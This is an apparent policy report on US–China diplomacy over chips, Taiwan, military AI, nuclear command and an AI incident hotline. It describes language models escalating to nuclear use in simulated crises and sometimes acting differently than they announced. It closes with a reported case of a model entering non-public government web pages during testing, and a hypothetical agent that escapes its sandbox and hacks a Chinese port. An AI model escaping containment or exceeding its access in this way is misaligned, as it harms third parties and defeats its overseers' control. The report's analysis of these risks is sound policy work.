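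Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) compares the shield with the Confederacy's hopes in the American Civil War. British mills relied on Southern cotton, so Southern leaders withheld it, expecting Britain to come to their aid. Britain stayed out of the war and bought more cotton from Egypt and India. Taiwan is not withholding anything, and advanced chips are far harder to replace than cotton. Still, the Arizona factories suggest that a country that depends on a threatened supplier will look for another one, whether or not it also defends the first.

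Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the shield could become a target. American export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, while the United States depends on them for its lead in AI, so China has less to lose than the United States if production stops. If Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage in AI, they might see an attack as a way to both take Taiwan and slow the Americans. They would also have a reason to act soon, before TSMC's American factories can replace the ones in Taiwan. China would then resemble Fearon's declining country, which attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

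An attack on Taiwan might narrow the American lead in computing power without ending it. As a rough illustration, suppose the United States has nine units of computing power, China has one, and each would normally double its total every year. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the American total would stay at about nine. If Chinese factories added half a unit a year, China would have two units after two years, and the American lead would shrink from 9:1 to 4.5:1. That is a large change, but the United States would still be well ahead because its existing data centers would keep running, and China would have fought a war to narrow the gap. The calculation also assumes that Chinese chip factories could work normally through the war, which is doubtful.

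Beijing's recent behavior also counts against this argument. It has left 600,000 H200 chips in storage, which a government desperate for computing power would not do. Chinese leaders may still become more worried about AI.

Others think chips hardly affect China's decision on whether to attack Taiwan. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC's founding in 1987, and the two sides exchanged artillery fire over Taiwan's outlying islands in the 1950s. Every Chinese leader since Mao has made unification a central goal. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that TSMC is not Taiwan's "shield of last resort" and that the island's safety depends on its armed forces, allies and democracy. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told chip executives that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed countries would seize territory even at the expense of their economies.

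Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter most in Beijing, and Bloomberg Economics thinks a move toward formal independence is the most likely trigger for an invasion. We cannot learn much from the years of peace so far, because American military power or doubts about the Chinese army could explain them just as well as chips. Chips probably have little influence on whether China wants Taiwan, but some influence on when and how it might act. For example, China could pressure the island through a customs "inspection" of ships without bombing its factories. Chips may matter more in Washington, where they give a president who doubts the case for defending Taiwan a practical reason to do it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) uses this argument to support closer cooperation on chips.

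If that is right, the move to Arizona gives China less reason to attack Taiwan in order to hurt American AI, but it also gives the United States less reason to defend the island.

### Taipei's absence from the talks

One Taiwanese policy, the "N-2" rule, directly affects the technology race. It keeps TSMC's newest processes on the island and limits the company's factories abroad to processes at least two generations older. The New York Times called the rule unofficial, and it seems to be applied loosely. When TSMC starts making 3-nanometer chips in Arizona in 2027, its factory there will be only one generation behind on a simple count, because the next full generation after 2-nanometer will still be a year from mass production. Feifei Hung, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, points out that controlling a technology is different from having a say in how other countries bargain over it.

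Taiwan does negotiate with the United States, and has had to make concessions. Under a trade deal in January 2026, Taiwanese companies avoided some American tariffs by promising to build factories in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit guarantees to help them move. But Taiwan has no way to use such investments to gain influence over what Trump tells Xi.

After the May summit, Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, although the United States had assured Taiwan since 1982 that it would not consult Beijing about such sales. A package worth about $14 billion, including air defense missiles, has been stuck in a White House review for months. Before the September summit, Beijing reportedly threatened to call off Xi's visit if Washington approved the package, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). Two days after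 the presidents met, analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might keep waiting because two more meetings were due that year. The sale was still stalled in mid-November, according to Wu and Lai's *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

With a summit every two months or so, Trump can keep putting off a decision to protect the next meeting, which gives China a long delay without an announced change of policy. Administration officials insist that the policy has not changed, and some evidence supports them. Washington approved a separate $11 billion arms package in December 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the unofficial American embassy in Taipei published a photograph of the two coast guards on joint patrol. Delay still matters for Taiwan, because missiles cannot deter an attack until they arrive.

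In May, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts." The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* connects this omission to the disagreement over what "strategic stability" means. Foreign Minister Wang Yi tied the phrase to China's "core interests" and to three joint statements from 1972, 1979 and 1982, which deal largely with Taiwan. Washington used it mainly to describe a calmer trade relationship. If the United States sold missiles to Taiwan, China could therefore accuse it of breaking the agreement, and American officials could reply that they had never promised to stop such sales.

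The omission from the fact sheet probably made the summit easier, much as vague wording helped with hacking and TikTok. It also leaves progress on trade or AI dependent on an issue that neither the Board of Trade nor the Board of Investment covers.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

The United States could not have kept advanced chipmaking machines from China without help from the Netherlands and Japan. American companies make many of the machines, but ASML's lithography machines need Dutch export licenses, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all of the equipment that coats wafers for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. After the three governments reached a deal in January 2023, Japan's restrictions took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, nearly a year after the American ones. In the meantime, Chinese factories stocked up on ASML's older machines. China accounted for 46% of ASML's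 machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, partly because other customers were buying less.

The allies' veto has limits. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States claims the right to restrict foreign products that contain such parts. When it extended that claim to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar controls. The threat of American rules thus helps Washington persuade its allies to go along when it wants to tighten controls.

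Washington cannot loosen every export control on its own. Chipmaking machines would probably be a stronger offer to China than Nvidia chips, but Trump cannot promise Xi an extreme-ultraviolet machine, because the Dutch government would have to license the sale. The Dutch government would probably listen to Washington, but it would also have to consider its own security and its allies in the European Union.

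Japan also shows how little a bilateral truce protects other countries. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. Two months later, with the Busan truce in effect, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to any other buyer there that might strengthen it.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, many of which cost a few cents and go into cars. It was owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States had put on the Entity List in December 2024. The affiliates rule of September 2025 therefore meant that Nexperia would need licenses for American technology too.

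On 30 September 2025, just after that rule came out, the Dutch economy minister took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. He used a 1952 emergency law that no minister had used before, and said he feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

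China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. By the end of the month, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. The Dutch decision had led to a new supply crisis while Washington and Beijing were trying to end their own.

The presidents settled part of the Nexperia dispute in Busan. China agreed to allow exports of the chips, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, which removed one of the pressures on the company. But a few days before the summit, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to its main Chinese plant, complaining that the plant's managers no longer followed instructions. Neither president could order it to resume shipments. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but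 he had no power over the court, which in February 2026 kept the chief executive suspended and ordered an investigation into the company.

American policy was one cause of the dispute. Court papers show that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The minister denied acting under American pressure. An American rule, a Dutch emergency law and a Chinese export ban together stopped a Japanese company's car production in Mexico, and ending the crisis required more than a bargain between the two presidents.

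### What Washington and Beijing can decide

The United States and China can settle a matter alone if each can carry out its side by giving orders to its own officials. This is true of tariffs, soybean purchases and licenses for rare earths bound for the United States. It is mostly true of Nvidia chip sales, although TSMC makes the chips and Taiwan has required its own licenses for exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, since June 2025. The two governments cannot settle sales of chipmaking machines alone, because the Dutch and Japanese governments issue export licenses too. A treaty on nuclear weapons would probably need Russia as well.

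In the dispute over Taiwan, the two governments control only their own behavior. China could agree to hold fewer military exercises if the United States sold Taiwan fewer weapons, but China can resume exercises in a day, while missiles take years to build and deliver. A Taiwan with fewer missiles would also be weaker in every later dispute. Finland refused to give Stalin the islands he demanded in 1939 for the same reason. And the two presidents could not make the Taiwanese accept unification, which most of them reject.

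Even peaceful unification between China and Taiwan would not end the competition over chips. Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China gained control of the island's chip industry. The United States would then have to treat its most important chip supplier as part of a rival's territory.

An agreement on AI itself would need fewer other governments. The United States and China have received more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power since 2022, so a deal between them on how to train or use the most capable models would cover most of the hardware even if no other government signed it.

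## Human control over nuclear weapons and military AI

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This one-sentence agreement was the first between an American and a Chinese president on AI in war. Two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent described a broader understanding that a human should take part in any major military action. Both are rules of conduct, and neither government has a way to check that the other follows them.

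### The Lima statement

Both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons, with a one-word difference. The presidents "affirmed" the need for human control in the American summary and "stressed" it in the Chinese one, both reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. According to the American summary, they also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner." The first Chinese summary left this out, but a nearly identical sentence appeared the next day in the Chinese foreign ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

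The statement took a long time to negotiate. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said he would seek a global accord barring AI from authorizing a nuclear strike without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Biden's aides hoped to make progress with China when the presidents met in California that November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* says they came away with only a plan for Sullivan to keep talking with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. The United States had already made the commitment on its own, so it had little to offer China in return.

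Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls more than a year of negotiation over what might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit." Chinese officials generally distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would be publicly disagreeing with Russia if it accepted.

In Lima, China agreed only to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, a conference on military AI in Seoul had produced a broader text, which called for human control over "all actions" critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. The United States had made a similar promise in its 2022 nuclear strategy. China did not sign the Seoul text, as Fortune (2024) reported, but it may have had reasons other than the text's scope, such as its sponsorship by an American ally. Under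 the Lima statement, a computer could detect incoming missiles, work out where they came from, choose the targets for a counterattack and recommend firing, as long as a president made the final decision. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the text from the next conference in the series, in Spain.

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. When a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration had promised to keep the agreement, he said it obviously had not.

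### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described the new understanding on the American channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the summit. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him. He called the technology SI, for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

He gave at least three versions of the rule in one interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes." In the second, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." In the third, nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved." If an admiral approved an operation on Monday and 500 drones then chose their own targets until Friday, that would satisfy the third version but break the first.

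The Chinese account is vaguer. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control." The report does not mention military AI or present Xi's remark as something Trump had agreed to, although it lists a plan for "strategic stability" as agreed. Xi's words could also refer to a different danger, an AI system escaping its makers' control.

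This does not mean that Bessent invented the understanding. The first Chinese summary after Lima also left out the sentence on military AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump separately said he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work. Both accounts include human control of AI as a general aim, but only the American one contains a military rule.

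| Text | Role for humans | Covers warnings and advice from AI? | US and Chinese support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, September 2024 | Control over actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision | Yes | United States only |
| Lima, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involvement in major military actions | Unclear | Described by Bessent; not in Xinhua's report |

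### How AI could start or widen a war

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterward, which gave its leaders time to be sure what had happened. It is now building the means to fire back before the first warheads land. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command center in three or four minutes. AI could analyze the data faster and leave leaders more time to think. But if each side fears that the other can decide faster, both may hand more of the work to machines and give their leaders less time.

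Warnings can also be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet computer reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket launches. A modern AI system might avoid that mistake but make others, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on.

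How far a commander should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. If a commander in a crisis over Taiwan puts the chance at one in 1,000, the same alarm seems about 91% likely to be real. The commander would be right to take it seriously if the rival had become more likely to attack, but trusting it would be a disastrous mistake if fear alone had raised the estimate.

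People may also defer to a machine when they should overrule it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified both planes as missiles, and the crews had very little time to question it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested this tendency by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. In Gaza, according to Israeli officers quoted in *+972 Magazine* in 2024, soldiers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target that an AI system had suggested. The Israeli army disputed the account, but if it is accurate, the soldiers who approved these targets had little control over the decision.

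AI might also help one side find the other's hidden weapons. China moves some missiles on trucks, and both countries hide missiles in submarines, so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. AI can search satellite images and underwater recordings far faster than human analysts. Suppose China had 100 hidden launchers and the United States could find and destroy each one with probability p, independently of the others.

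| p | Launchers that survive on average | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

Even at 99%, a disarming strike would be more likely than not to leave the attacker facing nuclear retaliation. But missile defenses might stop a few surviving missiles, and the launchers' chances of survival may not be independent. If an AI system learned to recognize a feature shared by all the trucks, it might find nearly all of them at once. Chinese planners cannot know p, and they may assume the worst. They could respond by building more missiles or preparing to fire on warning. Either step would make the United States less safe, even if it had never planned to strike first.

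Past incidents suggest that drones can make clashes less dangerous. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone and returned it within a week. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump called off an attack on Iran, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion. In these cases, however, leaders had time to decide how to react. If both sides' drones can return fire on their own, a fight might spread before anyone in Washington or Beijing hears about it. Commanders may also take bigger risks with drones because no crew is aboard.

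### What crisis games have found

No country has fought a nuclear war with AI, so researchers study the danger with games. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one of the largest games with human players, which was about cyberattacks, a closely related problem. Its 580 players, including officials and military officers, were divided into teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own might be vulnerable, and others faced both conditions or neither.

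Fear of being hacked did not push players to use nuclear weapons early. Being able to hack the rival seemed more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Some teams that feared for their own command system wanted to automate launches or let lower-ranking officers order them. The Lima statement rules out automated launches, though that promise would be hardest to keep when leaders have the same fear. It does not rule out letting lower-ranking officers order a launch.

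In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then used language models to simulate teams in the same crisis. The overall patterns were similar, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the results depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the discussion. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the model had to write out the players' debate, the simulated players agreed with each other far too easily.

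Models that play against each other have escalated much further. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in, and threats led to counterthreats more often than to concessions. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

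In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

The 95% in Payne's study is not the probability of a nuclear war, because he designed the scenarios as severe crises with nuclear options available. Neither models nor human players face real losses in a game, so real leaders would probably be more cautious than both. The models he tested are also out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. Games are better for showing how a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how likely war is. Payne's result with the deadline, for example, is a reason to worry about a model that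 advises a president who has ten minutes to decide. Nobody is known to be planning to let a language model order a nuclear strike, so the models' advice matters more than the moves they make themselves. A more useful experiment would give officials an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong and count how often they overrule it.

### What a promise is worth if nobody can check it

To verify the Lima statement, American inspectors would have to examine China's nuclear command system, and Chinese inspectors would have to examine the American one. Either inspection would show a rival what to attack first, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspections would also prove little, because engineers could change the software after the inspectors left, and an organization chart would not show whether an officer thinks hard about a launch order or approves whatever the software recommends.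 Sullivan notes that counting algorithms and working out everything they can do is very different from counting missiles.

Skeptics can point to 1998, when Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and either could have aimed its missiles again within minutes. The Lima statement may be similar. By Sullivan's own account, nobody was about to do what it forbids, so both sides gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it.

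The promise could help by influencing people inside each government. Officers and engineers who oppose automating a weapon can cite their president's commitment, and a ministry that has written a rule into its plans will tend to buy equipment that follows it. In December 2024, the US Congress passed a law making it national policy to keep AI from weakening the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a nuclear order. But that law built on older American policy and would probably have passed without the Lima meeting. There is no public evidence that the promise changed any Chinese plan.

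An unverified rule can also restrain only one side. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections. The United States had already given up its program, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing.

The nuclear promise is less vulnerable to this kind of cheating because neither leader has much to gain by breaking it. The Communist Party's control over the army is a central principle of Chinese politics, and Xi would hardly want a computer to start a nuclear war on his behalf, whatever the Americans did. A government would have more to gain if it feared that an attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because of that fear. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker, so even then humans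 would remain involved. A promise not to attack the other side's command system could keep such fears from growing. It might do more good than the Lima statement, though it would be just as hard to verify.

The temptation to break a promise of human control is much stronger with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones. A drone that needs a human to approve each shot can't fire once the enemy jams its radio link, while an autonomous one can keep fighting. Keeping to the Shenzhen understanding therefore takes more restraint than keeping to the Lima statement, but the Shenzhen wording is looser and Beijing's support for it is less certain.

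### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Both militaries are preparing for the kind of war in which that temptation would arise. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, explicitly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which does not mean that a person has to approve every shot. China displayed uncrewed submarines, combat drones and robotic ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and its military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up every stage of a battle.

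When members of a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive harm met in Geneva in November 2026, they had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The United States largely wanted to leave controls to each country under existing humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The Pentagon had set up its own working group on the subject. Around 100 countries favored binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and all 128 members had to agree.

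*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft called for members to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include "prohibitions and restrictions" but might not be binding. Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions." By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

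The members now have two years to draft an instrument by consensus, which means the United States and Russia can each veto the result. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, told the news agency AFP that the members should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). That would be useful even without a new treaty, because the law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians but does not explain how a machine should do it.

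Hours before the final text, Bessent had praised the agreement with Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions. A government can favor human control and still refuse to let a treaty define it, but the two positions together suggest that Washington prefers rules it can interpret for itself. China did something similar in 2018, when it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, kept learning on their own and could not be switched off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would not affect most military drones.

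Supporters of binding rules could leave the consensus process and write their own treaty, as governments did with land mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, China and Russia joined neither treaty. The United States and China, the countries most likely to face each other's autonomous weapons in the Taiwan Strait, would probably stay out of a new one too.

### The meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin

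On the day he met Xi, Trump also held a three-way summit in Shenzhen with Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin, the first of its kind. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In it, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

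Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, place or agenda. The leaders of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at the use of nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, so no treaty now caps the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals.

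Trump has wanted a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear weapons since his first term. The Korea Times reports that China has always refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. China has more than 600 warheads. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, written after a meeting in late 2023, put the American total at roughly 3,800 and the Russian at 4,500. If an attack destroyed 90% of each arsenal, China would have about 60 warheads left and the United States 380.

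It is hard to find a warhead limit that would suit the United States, Russia and China. An equal limit of 600 would require Washington and Moscow to scrap most of their warheads. An equal limit of several thousand would let China keep building for many years, which Washington wants to prevent. If each country froze its arsenal at its current size, China would be agreeing in writing to a permanently smaller one. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so Beijing can expect better terms if it waits. The United States made a similar choice in 1972 about putting multiple warheads on one missile, when it was ahead and did not want to stop.

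Verification is a further obstacle for China. A country with thousands of warheads can show inspectors where many of them are and still be safe, but China has relied on hiding a smaller force. As AI gets better at finding missiles, what inspectors learn would become more useful to an attacker. Chinese officials also say the United States should begin by promising never to use nuclear weapons first, as China has done since 1964. In July 2024, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

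The Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI, but the promised dialogue would be a natural place to extend the Lima statement to early warning and to advice for commanders. Russia would take part this time, so China could agree without breaking with Moscow. However, Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

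## The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Putin could dismiss the Shenzhen declaration because it called for no specific action. The AI agreement that Trump and Xi had announced in Washington two months earlier calls for slightly more. The United States and China are to hold a dialogue on AI and open a line for warning each other of AI incidents. As of early December 2026, neither government seems to have said publicly which incidents count, who answers the line or what a caller must disclose.

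### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi first agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. At the time, talks on any subject were an achievement. Strategic communication between the two countries had almost collapsed when Biden took office in 2021 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In the spring of 2023, they still had practically no active channel apart from meetings of their most senior officials (Pacific Forum, 2024).

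The AI talks took another six months to arrange. In January 2024, Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met for more than 12 hours in Bangkok to follow up on Woodside, according to a chronology by ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US–China relations. They planned a first AI meeting for the spring.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterward that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, and they wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules.

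Each side wanted to discuss something the other would not negotiate. American officials had said before the meeting that they would not bargain over their technology controls, which were what China most wanted to change. China had little reason to discuss its own misuse of AI with a country that was cutting off its chips. The choice of delegates may not have helped either. A diplomat in charge of relations with the United States is well suited to discussing AI as one more item in a political dispute, but less suited to comparing ways to test a model.

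In August 2024 the two governments were still talking about holding a second round at a suitable time, but it never took place. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November, the one result of that period, seems to have come mainly from Sullivan's talks with Wang rather than from the Geneva format.

### Mythos and the return to talks

Official talks on AI resumed only after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, in April 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the model increased concern about AI at high levels in both countries.

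The two governments had different reasons to worry. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so Chinese banks and hospitals could not use Mythos to find the holes in their own software, and an American agency might use it to find them first. The Americans were ahead, but probably not for long. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that is right, one that matched Mythos's April abilities would arrive around October or November, and anyone could download it, including criminals whom neither government controls.

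After the May summit in Beijing, the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but announced few details. In July, Reuters reported that the talks would be part of Xi's September visit. Asia Times expected them to deal mainly with the risks of the most capable models and with the protection of intellectual property. It also reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. The commentators pointed to AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries. This interpretation could make talks harder, because a government that takes a request for talks as a sign of weakness may hold out for concessions.

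Scott Bessent and He Lifeng held the first exchange in New York on 20 September, during their trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered it in one sentence, but Bessent gave more detail. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), he described an emergency line, named runaway AI agents as one of the main risks, and said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November.

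Putting AI into the trade talks solved one of the problems at Geneva, because He could now complain about chip controls to someone who had a say in them. But it also made the AI talks depend on the trade truce lasting.

### What the two governments announced

The White House published its account late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each has three sentences on AI, and the news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

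| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text does not use the term. The difference is probably harmless while both names mean the same thing. But it could cause trouble if a fairly simple program did serious damage and one side argued that it was not intelligent enough to count.

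Apart from the name, the two texts are similar, much more so than the accounts of military AI after Shenzhen. They could match this closely because they contain little detail, and neither defines an incident. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

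According to that commentary, the negotiators still had to define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. They also had to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. Yuyuan Tantian also wants some consequence for a government that fails to report. No American official seems to have proposed one.

### The exchange due in November

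On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's September summary had listed neither subject. A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

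Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting repeats Xi's general call for more communication on AI risks but does not mention the dialogue or the channel. The Chinese news company Caixin published Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on 24 November, after the summit, with a note that the exchange was still due that month. Abiri wanted the two countries to talk next about what developers must do before they release a system.

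As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the exchange took place. It may have happened quietly around the summit, since Bessent had expected it to cover keeping humans in charge and came home describing an understanding on that subject, though only for military decisions. But officials would have had good reason to announce an agreed definition of an incident, so the channel probably has not been set up yet.

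### A runaway agent in a Chinese port

An accident similar to the kind the channel is meant for has already happened between two friendly countries. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

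Suppose the same kind of accident involves the United States and China. On a Friday night, an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent finds a hole in its test environment and gets onto the internet. It works out that files on the computers that schedule ships at a Chinese port would help it finish its task, so it breaks into them, and cranes at the port begin to stop.

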